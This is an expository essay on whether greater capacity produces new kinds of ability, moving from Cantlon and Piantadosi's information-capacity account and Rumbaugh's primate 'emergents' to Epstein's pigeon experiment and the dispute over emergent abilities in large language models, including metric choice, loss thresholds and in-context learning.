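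The main test is whether an animal can compare relations. A pair of apples matches a pair of bananas because each pair contains two of the same thing, even though apples and bananas differ. To see this, the animal must compare one relation of sameness with another. Analogies, such as "a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse", require the same ability.

Some animals do pass tests of this kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, point out that crows have matched pairs by relation and that chimpanzees have done so with the help of tokens that stand for "same" and "different". But an animal can sometimes succeed without comparing relations. Colombo and Scarf mention that this may be true of pigeons that sort whole arrays of pictures into "same" and "different". Arrays of different pictures have more variety than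 arrays of identical ones, so a pigeon can give the right answer by noticing variety. Penn and colleagues can therefore accept much of the animals' success and still maintain that there is a gap between human and animal minds.

They describe the gap, however, as a discontinuity in "the degree" to which people and animals can approximate a symbol system. This puts their position closer to Darwin's than the title suggests. If animals can approximate such a system at all, they have some of the ability, and the question becomes why people are so much better at it.

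### Deriving a difference in kind from capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that human thought differs in kind from that of other animals because the human brain handles more information. Information capacity is their term for how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They connect this capacity with the number and density of neurons in the cortex, and they see no need for a special evolved device for grammar, tools or understanding other minds.

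Their central argument is about memory. A learner that can hold four items in mind can describe the sequence ABAB as "AB, twice" and guess how it continues. A learner that can hold only three will see ABA or BAB, neither of which contains a repeated pair. Practice doesn't help, because the learner never has the whole pattern in mind at once.

To find where patterns begin to appear, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a model that builds short programs from simple operations, such as joining two items or repeating a group. They compared the length of each possible sequence with the length of the shortest program that produces it. For very short sequences, the program is never shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner can do no better than memorise. Shorter programs appear only once the learner can hold more than four or five items in memory. Being able to hold one or two more items can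 therefore allow a learner to use a rule instead of memorising the sequence.

This is a much better argument than the change of sign in Rumbaugh's scores, because it explains why adding to an amount should produce a new ability. However, the exact threshold depends on the operations the model starts with, and the argument fits the animal data imperfectly. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five numerals that flashed briefly on a screen about as well as people. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and people scored 80. If chimpanzees can hold five items, they should already be at or near the point where patterns become visible. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that apes usually remember much less. In a game that requires finding matching cards, chimpanzees and macaques kept track of fewer than four cards, while people kept track of about twelve.

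The second argument comes from the mathematics of computing. A device can check that a string consists of AB repeated over and over by storing only the last letter. To check that a string consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, it has to keep count, which a device with a fixed amount of memory can't do if the string is long enough. There is a gap between these two kinds of device. If a device's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the string, it can recognise only patterns that a device with fixed memory can also recognise. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe this as a jump in kind caused by a small increase in amount.

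The theorem is correct, but it doesn't locate the border between apes and people, because it concerns strings of unlimited length. Every real brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking people are on the same side of the gap as pigeons. Phase transitions raise the same difficulty, since they are exactly sharp only in infinite systems. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves note that people struggle with sentences that have more than two clauses nested inside each other. The argument still shows that a brain with more memory can follow a pattern further, which is a difference of degree.

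Their comparative evidence is mainly about speed. In one task, the animal must pick the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent correct and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200. These figures fit a general difference in capacity, but they have the weakness Thomas described: they also depend on eyesight, dexterity and motivation. The children could also benefit from instruction.

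Crows provide better evidence and help with the problem of body weight. Monkeys weigh many times more than crows, yet crows perform about as well on several tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi explain this by the density of neurons, which is similar in the two groups. If they are right, a small brain with tightly packed neurons can perform as well as a larger one, so performance doesn't depend on body size, or on brain size as such.

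Capacity is hard to measure independently of the performance it is supposed to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that it can vary with the material, and that people and animals can save space by grouping items. A person who remembers 1-9-4-5 as the end of a war uses one place in memory instead of four. If investigators estimate an animal's capacity from its failure at complex rules, they cannot use that estimate to explain the same failure. They would need to measure capacity on one kind of task and use the result to predict which rules the animal can learn on another.

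Cantlon and Piantadosi think that a token for "same" helps a chimpanzee because it replaces two objects and their relation with a single item, which leaves room in memory for the comparison. On Penn and colleagues' view, the token supplies a symbol that the animal could not have formed by itself. An experimenter could test these explanations by withholding the tokens and reducing the load on memory in another way, such as by leaving all the objects in view for as long as the animal likes. A chimpanzee that then succeeds had lacked room in memory, while one that still fails probably lacks something that more memory would not provide.

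## Untrained behaviour from trained parts: Rumbaugh's emergents

Results on the Transfer Index convinced Duane Rumbaugh that primates with large brains can learn in a way that small-brained ones can't. He also collected cases in which animals did something useful that nobody had taught them, and came to think these needed their own category.

Skinner sorted learned behaviour into two classes. Respondents are reflex-like reactions to a signal, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that regularly came before food. Operants are actions that an animal initiates and repeats because of their results, as when a rat presses a lever that delivers food. In 1996 Rumbaugh, Washburn and Hillix added a third class in *Respondents, Operants, and Emergents*. They defined emergents as new responses that nobody has specifically rewarded and that require operations "more complex than association". They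 held that some of these operations appear naturally only in a sufficiently complex brain, and that this complexity depends on the brain's size and how richly its parts connect. Their main example was language.

Under this definition, an emergent is a new behaviour produced by a new mechanism. Researchers can confirm that the behaviour is new from training records showing that nobody rewarded it. They can't confirm the new mechanism this way, because an animal might do something new by ordinary association.

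Rumbaugh, Washburn and Hillix compared respondents, operants and emergents on eleven features. Thomas (2001) points out in *Hazards of “Emergentism” in Psychology* that they gave respondents and operants the same answer on every feature, and emergents the opposite answer on every feature except repetition.

| Feature | Respondents and operants | Emergents |
|---|---|---|
| Has a well-defined signal or other antecedent | Yes | No |
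| Depends on experience with specific, limited antecedents and consequences | Yes | No |
| Requires a visible response during learning | Yes | No |
| Conditionable to a particular signal | Yes | No |
| Grows out of broad classes of experience | No | Yes |
| Repetition is important | Yes | Yes, with some doubt |
| Provides new kinds of response for new situations | No | Yes |
| Appears in new problems and transfer tests | No | Yes |
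| Combines separately acquired responses | No | Yes |
| Particularly sensitive to early rearing | No | Yes |
| Depends on the task together with the animal, including its brain | No | Yes |

They took Mill's mental chemistry as their model, with separately acquired responses in place of simple ideas. Rumbaugh and Washburn's later book gives quantity a larger role. *Non-Human Nature*, a review of the book from the Association for Psychological Science, describes emergents as arising often, but not inevitably, when an animal accumulates knowledge and then reorganises it. For example, an animal gets better at comparing things with practice, but using comparisons to sort things into classes is a new ability. This is close to Mill's view that ideas fuse only after a great deal of repetition, and it is just as vague about how much accumulation is needed.

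### Foods and tools

Sherman and Austin were chimpanzees who worked every day with lexigrams, geometric patterns that stand for words. They knew dozens, including names for foods they ate and for tools they used to get food out of puzzle boxes. Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (2010), in *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills*, describe how the two learned to sort the lexigrams for three foods and three tools, and then to label each of the six with one of two new lexigrams, meaning "food" and "tool". In the final test, the chimpanzees made one error between them when labelling 16 other food and tool lexigrams, which they had never seen paired with the new labels.

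The animals must have sorted the symbols by something they knew about the objects. They were not guessing, because even if the two of them made only 16 choices in total, someone tossing a coin would do as well only about once in 3,900 attempts. They had not memorised the answers, and they could not have relied on how the symbols looked, because the patterns are arbitrary.

Rumbaugh and his co-authors conclude that each symbol called up a representation of the object it stood for. But association can also explain the result if we add one link, an expectation of eating. A chimpanzee who has often used the symbol for a food and then eaten that food will expect to eat when he sees the symbol. During training he learns to choose the "food" label whenever he has this expectation, so he gives the same label to any symbol in the final test that arouses it. On this account, the symbols did mean something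 to the chimpanzees, but sorting them required nothing more complex than association.

Dugdale and Lowe (2000), in *Testing for symmetry in the conditional discriminations of language-trained chimpanzees*, gave Sherman, Austin and a third chimpanzee, Lana, a test that looks easier, in which an animal that has learned to match A to B has to match B to A without further training. Later researchers cite this experiment among the failures to find such reversals in animals. The earlier success still stands, but nobody could have predicted from the list of features that the chimpanzees would manage one untrained step and not the other.

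### Numerals

Two rhesus monkeys used a joystick to choose between two numerals on a screen, and received the number of food pellets that the chosen numeral represented. They first worked with 0 to 5, and then with 6 to 9 as well. The experimenters held back seven pairs of numerals for a final test, on which the monkeys together made only two errors. If each monkey chose once per pair, guessing would produce a result this good about once in 150 attempts.

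As *Primate Language and Cognition* explains, the monkeys got pellets whichever numeral they chose, so they did not have to pick the larger one. Rumbaugh concluded that they had worked out the relative values of all the numerals. They certainly had not learned the answer to each pair separately. But each numeral had its own reward, and a monkey could simply pick the one that had brought the better reward before. Someone who has had a good lunch at one café and a poor one at another can likewise choose between them without having compared them before.

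Rumbaugh and his colleagues reply that the monkeys weren't hungry, so the difference between three small pellets and four seems trivial. The monkeys' choices suggest that it still mattered to them.

Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1993), in *Processing of Ordinality and Transitivity by Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, used a design that makes this explanation harder to apply. Three chimpanzees learned to choose between neighbours in a series of five boxes, A to E, where the later box of each pair brought the reward. Box B was right against A and wrong against C, and box D was right against C and wrong against E, so neither had an obviously better record of reward. When the experimenters first offered B and D together, all three chimpanzees reliably chose D. When the numerals 1 to 5 replaced the boxes, one chimpanzee reliably chose 4 over 2, but the other two showed no preference. Chimpanzees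 have much larger brains than rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys' success with numerals may have depended heavily on the pellets.

### Kanzi and Alia

Kanzi, a bonobo, came to understand spoken English although nobody had set out to teach him. As an infant, he was present while researchers tried to teach lexigrams to his mother, Matata. They later tested him on more than 600 spoken requests that he had not heard before, and gave similar requests to Alia, a girl of two and a half. Both carried out about 70 per cent correctly without help.

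To avoid giving Kanzi hints, the people in the room with him listened to loud music so that they couldn't hear the requests. They lowered his score or Alia's if they had offered any explanation or encouragement. These controls make unconscious cueing unlikely, and Kanzi can't have memorised the answers because the requests were new.

We cannot tell from the overall score how much grammar he understood. He can correctly follow a request to put an apple in a bowl without attending to word order if he knows the words "apple" and "bowl" and what people usually do with such things. A request to put the bowl on the apple would be a better test. Alia could also have reached 70 per cent in a different way.

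Matata had the formal lessons but learned much less than her son. Rumbaugh thinks this may be because she grew up among wild bonobos until she was about six. One mother and son are weak evidence, but two other bonobos also came to understand speech after being raised from an early age among people who talked to them, and a chimpanzee did so to a more limited extent. Mother and son presumably had brains of similar size, so brain size cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier work had shown the opposite effect in chimpanzees that spent their first two years in impoverished conditions, which were still poor at complex learning some 12 years later.

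### Thomas's objection

Roger Thomas, the psychologist who had ranked learning in eight levels, debated emergents with Rumbaugh, Washburn and Hillix at a symposium in Louisville in 1999, and posted his paper online two years later. He accepted most of the features they listed, but worried that people would treat the word "emergent" as an explanation.

Thomas accepts "emergent" only as a summary of observations, and compares it to "fear". When a person sees a poisonous snake or a pointed gun and his heart races, "fear" summarises the connection between what he saw and how his body reacted. Thomas thinks the word adds nothing to those observations. Biologists, by contrast, used "gene" from 1909 for something physical that they expected to find and later did find. "Emergent", he argues, summarises the fact that animals with certain histories do certain things, so it can't also be the reason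 they do them.

The other use implies that the behaviour has no discoverable causes in earlier learning or in the brain. This is strong emergence, and Thomas compares it to vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special force. Biologists made progress by explaining the processes that vitalists had called inexplicable. Thomas thinks a psychologist who is content to call a mental process irreducible has given up on explaining it.

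Thomas was not sure his colleagues held this view, but he found hints of it. They had written, for example, that Mill's complex ideas were "more than just a composite" of simple ones. This is weak evidence, because Mill believed simple ideas cause complex ones. A chemist can likewise say that water is more than a mixture of two gases without denying that it has causes.

Thomas disagreed with Rumbaugh and his co-authors on four features.

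| Feature of emergents | Rumbaugh and colleagues | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined antecedent | No | Yes, though it may be hard to isolate |
| Dependence on specific and limited experience | No | Yes to "specific"; perhaps to "limited", depending on its meaning |
| Conditionable to a particular signal | No | Yes, if "conditionable" means learning |
| Particular sensitivity to early rearing | Yes | Probably not |

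Rumbaugh's side could answer the first three by saying that they deny only one kind of cause, and that Kanzi's upbringing as a whole taught him to understand speech, though no single signal or short series of rewarded trials did. In their 2010 chapter, they ask primatologists to find out which conditions produce emergents, which supports this reading. They also report that an eminent neuroscientist, asked how emergents form, replied "God only knows", the sort of answer Thomas feared.

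A weakness of this defence is that if "emergent" means only that nobody has traced the causes in detail, a behaviour stops being emergent as soon as somebody does. Hempel and Oppenheim had said much the same about emergent properties in general.

Thomas is less convincing on early rearing. He had trained squirrel monkeys to do some of the tasks that Rumbaugh's group associated with emergents. Most of these monkeys had grown up in the jungle, and he could not see how that had prepared them. But he trained them, whereas an emergent is supposed to appear without specific training, and a jungle is not an impoverished environment. The monkeys are a greater problem for the idea of a minimum brain, since squirrel monkeys have small brains and did badly on the Transfer Index. Thomas did not pursue this point, and he agreed that emergents depend partly on the brain.

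### A pigeon, a box and a banana

Rumbaugh and his colleagues describe a rhesus monkey that learned to chase a target on a screen with a cursor, which it controlled by moving a joystick with its foot. During training they never let it use its hand. When they first gave it the choice, it used only its hand, and did better than it ever had with its foot. They take this as evidence that the monkey had learned how the joystick and the cursor were related, rather than a particular movement.

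Skinner's reply to such cases was that apparently spontaneous behaviour belongs to a class of responses that past rewards have selected. Here the class might be any response that moves the joystick. Skinner's former collaborator Robert Epstein (1991) found this incomplete, because selection produces nothing new, in behaviour or in evolution, unless something else supplies the variation. So he agreed with Rumbaugh that reward was not enough, but he looked for the source of variation in simple, observable processes.

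Epstein's best-known experiments use a problem that Köhler had given to chimpanzees, in which the animal has to move a box under a hanging banana and climb on it. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, made the problem harder by putting the box behind a closed door. His pigeon had learned four things separately:

- to peck a small model of a banana within its reach;
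- to climb onto a box fixed to the floor;
- to open the door;
- to push a box towards a green spot.

The bird had also spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it. All this took about 16 hours over nine weeks, plus about 12 hours of earlier practice at pushing. The bird had never seen the door, the box and the banana together.

In the test, the bird stretched towards the banana, went to the door after about ten seconds and pecked it open. For nearly a minute it alternated between stretching towards the banana and pecking the open door. At 107 seconds it began to push the box out. It stopped halfway, climbed onto it and stretched towards the banana, which was still too far away. Eighteen seconds later it climbed up and tried again. Then it pushed the box past the banana, back, and past it again. It finally climbed up and pecked the banana after 237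 seconds.

Epstein explains the performance without assuming that the bird had a plan. When an action stops working, animals tend to return to others that used to work in similar conditions, a tendency he calls resurgence. The new scene also contained things that prompted each of the four trained actions, so the actions competed and the bird looked confused. Each action then changed the scene in a way that prompted the next. Opening the door exposed the box, and pushing the box towards the banana created a situation like those in which the bird had learned to climb and peck.

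Earlier experiments on the simpler problem, without the door, support this explanation. Three birds that had learned both to push the box towards a target and to climb and peck solved it in a minute or two. Birds that had not learned to climb or had not learned to push did not use the skill they lacked. Those that had learned to push, but never towards a target, pushed aimlessly, although one solved the problem after 14 minutes.

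The four-part experiment tested one bird once, and Epstein explained each move afterwards. In *Simulation Research in the Analysis of Behavior* (1984), he calls successful simulations of human behaviour in animals only "plausibility proofs". They show that a certain training history can produce a behaviour, but a person or an ape may arrive at the same behaviour in another way.

### Whether recombination needs a large brain

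The pigeon, whose brain weighs only about two grams, produced a new solution by combining separately acquired responses in a new situation, and nobody had rewarded the sequence. By those features the solution is an emergent. But if Epstein is right, it required no operation more complex than association, so behaviour can have the features of an emergent without the more complex operation that Rumbaugh's definition also includes.

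Nathan Emery, who reviewed Rumbaugh and Washburn's book for American Scientist (2004), complained that they concentrated on primates and ignored New Caledonian crows, which can make tools out of wire to reach food. He thought this toolmaking was a prime candidate for an emergent. He was also not convinced that the new category did much to explain intelligent behaviour.

Rumbaugh could reply that only some of the operations behind emergents need a large brain. He could add that Epstein made the pigeon's task easier by choosing the four actions that the problem required, making sure that the bird had learned them, and removing its useless habit of flying at the banana. Even so, Epstein points out that the box could easily have become stuck behind the open door. An ape with thousands of habits has to find the few that matter without such help, and a larger brain may be an advantage in doing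 so. To test this, an experimenter could train pigeons and apes in the same useful actions, add more and more irrelevant ones, and see when each species begins to fail.

The pigeon had found a new use for old abilities. When it twice climbed the box in the wrong place, it showed little sign of knowing what the box was for. Earlier birds had failed when they lacked a necessary action. Adding the fourth action made a solution possible, but that action was different in kind from the other three, so this is not a case of more of the same.

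Kanzi is a better candidate for a new ability, but much depends on how he used word order. If he could reliably distinguish two requests that differed only in word order, he had learned something beyond the meanings of the separate words. If he mostly recognised the words and did what was usual with the objects, he was recombining familiar parts as the pigeon did, but with far more of them.

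## Jumps in language models and the choice of metric

Language models are easier to compare by size than apes and monkeys are. Developers can build one design in several sizes, train each version on much the same text and give them all the same test. By 2022 several companies had published such results. Scores on many tests rose steadily with size, but on others the smaller models did no better than chance and only the largest did well.

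Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They began with a definition adapted from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, that emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and traced the idea to Anderson's "More Is Different". That definition covers even slow changes, such as people beginning to specialise in trades as a village grows into a town. For language models they used a narrower definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

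They also claimed that such abilities appear abruptly and that nobody could predict them by extending the trend from smaller models. The first claim doesn't follow from the definition, since an ability could be absent up to a certain size and then grow slowly. The second is true if the trend is a flat line of scores at chance level, but measuring the smaller models differently might reveal a trend that predicts the abilities better. Most of the later dispute is about these two claims.

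### Where the scores left chance level

Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the researcher writes a few solved examples into the prompt (the text the model has to continue) and puts a new problem at the end. The model's parameters do not change. Wei and colleagues measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table gives the scale at which each family of models first scored clearly above chance.

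| Task | Family | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Using directions in a grid described in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
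| Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on the last task, Word in Context, when it was given only one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded without those major changes, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

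The threshold for a given task differs from one family of models to another. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 before they could do simple arithmetic. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason for PaLM's advantage, and they warn against treating any particular size as necessary for an ability.

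The evidence for abruptness is weaker than the graphs suggest, because most model families came in only a few sizes. GPT-3's improvement on three-digit sums is fairly sharp, since it came between two models, one of which took about twice as much computation to train as the other. But on the exam questions, the Chinchilla family went from chance level at 7 billion parameters to well above it at 70 billion, with no model in between, and the larger model took about 66 times as much computation to train. For Gopher, the gap was a factor of about 43. We can't tell from two points so far apart whether the score jumped or climbed steadily.

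Wei and colleagues considered whether the metric might explain the jumps. They took six tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and measured the model's loss on the correct answers. The loss fell with size even among the small models that scored at chance, so these models were improving in a way the scores didn't measure. But they did not think this was the whole explanation, partly because they also saw jumps with metrics that give partial credit.

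### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three researchers at Stanford, generalized the suspicion about metrics in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many reported cases of emergence, by which they mean changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, come from the way researchers scored the answers.

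Suppose that an answer has L symbols, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all L symbols are right, so the average score is

p × p × … × p = pᴸ.

If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, its score on a ten-symbol answer is about 0.11 when p is 0.80, 0.60 when p is 0.95, and 0.90 when p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts errors per symbol to a quarter and takes the score from poor to respectable.

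To connect p with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per symbol falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)⁻ᵃ,

where a and c are positive constants. Since p = exp(−loss), the exact-match score is exp(−L × loss). In the example below, the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, and the answer has ten symbols.

| Relative size | Loss per symbol | p | Exact match | Average number of wrong symbols |
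|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.0003 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong symbols falls at every step, but under exact match the first three models look like failures. A short test makes this worse, because with only 100 questions the second model will almost certainly get none entirely right and score zero. If its developers then skip two sizes and train the fifth model, they will see the score jump from zero to 37 per cent.

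On this formula, longer answers shift the whole curve towards larger models, and if each step along the axis is a tenfold increase in size, the curve gets no steeper. Doubling L has the same effect on the score as doubling the loss, which in this example means using a model a tenth of the size. So as answers get longer, more of the flat stretch at the bottom falls within the range of sizes that developers have trained.

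Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. In the extreme case, where the symbols are either all right or all wrong, the exact-match score is p, and the effect disappears. Real tasks lie between independence and this extreme, so only measurement can show whether the formula fits a given task.

### Three tests of the explanation

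In the first test, GPT-3 models of four sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as model size increased. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same answers by edit distance, which counts the symbols one must add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the scores improved smoothly. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than guessing would. As the answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly as pᴸ predicts.

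This is good evidence that small models had some of the ability that the earlier scores suggested they lacked. It is weaker evidence that ability grew smoothly with size, because the four models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and no metric could show whether ability jumped somewhere between the last two.

The second test surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. It used a measure of abruptness that BIG-Bench's creators had proposed. The measure's magnitude is the difference between the best and worst scores divided by the size of a typical step from one model to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared step). For example, scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a value of 4, while scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 give 40. At most five of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks ever produced a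 high value.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92 per cent of these appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. The 92 per cent figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. A better check is to score the same answers with a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for four multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, and the jump disappeared under a continuous metric.

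They also warn that someone who looks at enough graphs will find a jump by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, and put the total at around a million combinations. The product is actually about 88,000, which is still large enough for their warning to apply.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and then reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as they grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly with size when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

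The third test proves that a choice of metric can create a jump when underlying performance has none. It cannot establish how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

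### Partial credit and multiple choice

An obvious reply is that a fully correct answer is often the only useful one. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. If a user wants to know whether a model can do her arithmetic, the right metric is exact match, not edit distance. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want.

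The reply is right about usefulness, but it does not show that the larger model has an ability the smaller one lacks altogether. A model that gets eight digits out of ten right has some of the ability, just as the person who cannot read the bottom line of the optician's chart can still see. The larger model differs from it only in degree, even if people would pay only for the larger one.

Wei and colleagues' evidence from partial credit is weak, because some metrics that give partial credit can still turn a small improvement in the model into a large rise in score. One of the metrics they used, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that the model's text shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU multiplies the results for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any of these makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero,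 because it contains no run of four. In simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, both fell sharply when the error rate per symbol rose slightly.

Wei and colleagues have a stronger case with multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice and pᴸ does not apply. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to the cut-off in the metric. With two options, a model's score on a question jumps from no credit to full credit when the probability it gives the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51. But a test usually has many questions, and if some are easier than others, models will pass the cut-off on different questions at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. The average will jump only if models pass the cut-off on many questions at about the same size, and the cut-off does not explain why they would.

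### Thresholds in loss

The best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation comes from an experiment that measured scale differently. A small model trained on a lot of text can do better than a large one trained on little. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

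Researchers trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the finished models, and tested three repeatedly during training. Across 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores rose. These were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. The metric explanation does not easily account for this shared threshold, because an exam answer is one letter and a mathematics problem takes several steps. If the jumps came from the number of symbols in an answer,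 the longer answers should have needed a lower loss.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics. The first was the average probability the model gave to the correct option. This too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose.

The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score improved even before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but they showed that a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident, without learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that always gives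 A a probability of 1 gets an average of 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of one quarter gets 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 beat guessing, and no model achieved one before the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, then guessing scores 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability to choose the correct answers would still appear in a jump. The division is a guess, but a reasonable one, because without it the smallest model's score on one task would be implausibly good.

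Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in their own data. On three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's probabilities for the right and wrong answers moved together as the models grew, and separated only at about the scale where accuracy rose. This separation would not have been visible in the probabilities of the right answers alone.

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. To recover the older definition, they use a standard formula for how loss depends on size when the amount of training text is fixed:

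loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)ᵃ.

Here L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and a are constants. If an ability needs a loss below some threshold η, the model needs more than

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)⁻¹ᐟᵃ

parameters. The required size grows very large as η approaches L∞, and if η is below L∞, no model trained on that amount of text will be large enough.

Du and colleagues used continuous metrics for only two of the four sets of questions, so pᴸ could still explain the results on the mathematics problems. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into symbols. Once the loss falls below that threshold, scores climb gradually, so the graph has a corner like the one in the random network at one link per node. The experiment therefore supports the view that some abilities are absent up to a point and then grow, but not the view that they arrive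 all at once.

We also don't know what happens at the loss where scores on the four late tests begin to rise. Another multiple-choice test, in which the answers come from a passage in the prompt, improved from the start, which is evidence against the idea that the models were learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning the subjects. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are harder, which is plausible but does not explain why they all begin to improve at the same loss.

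A later experiment with much smaller models gave similar results. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to recall a sequence from earlier in their input and continue it. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but one of the abilities appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in models of every size. In another comparison, however, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

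### Learning from examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that most supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as the solved examples in few-shot prompts, without any change to its parameters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists this explanation alongside those based on metrics and loss.

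Their design separated conditions that earlier work had mixed. They tested models of many sizes on a range of tasks, including ones that others had called emergent, with and without solved examples in the prompt. They also compared ordinary models with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Because they suspected that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples, the crucial condition was an ordinary model without examples. They found little sign of emergent abilities in that condition.

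If this is right, the many seemingly separate abilities are uses of one general ability. That matters for anyone who fears that each increase in size might bring an unrelated new skill. It is consistent with Wei and colleagues' curves, because almost all of them came from tests with examples in the prompt, which the larger models used successfully and the smaller ones did not. The question of what changed with size now applies to in-context learning.

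Testing without examples may also underestimate a model's ability. An ordinary model only continues text, so it may follow a bare question with another question instead of an answer. It may fail because it lacks the ability, or only because the prompt did not indicate what to do. Examples can teach a task or merely identify it, and comparing scores with and without them does not show which happened.

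### Two meanings of "emergent"

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues' definition does not require an ability to appear suddenly, while Schaeffer and colleagues attack the claim that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing metric but grows smoothly under a finer one. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the smaller models lacked the ability entirely, but if emergence must be sharp and unpredictable, the ability should not count.

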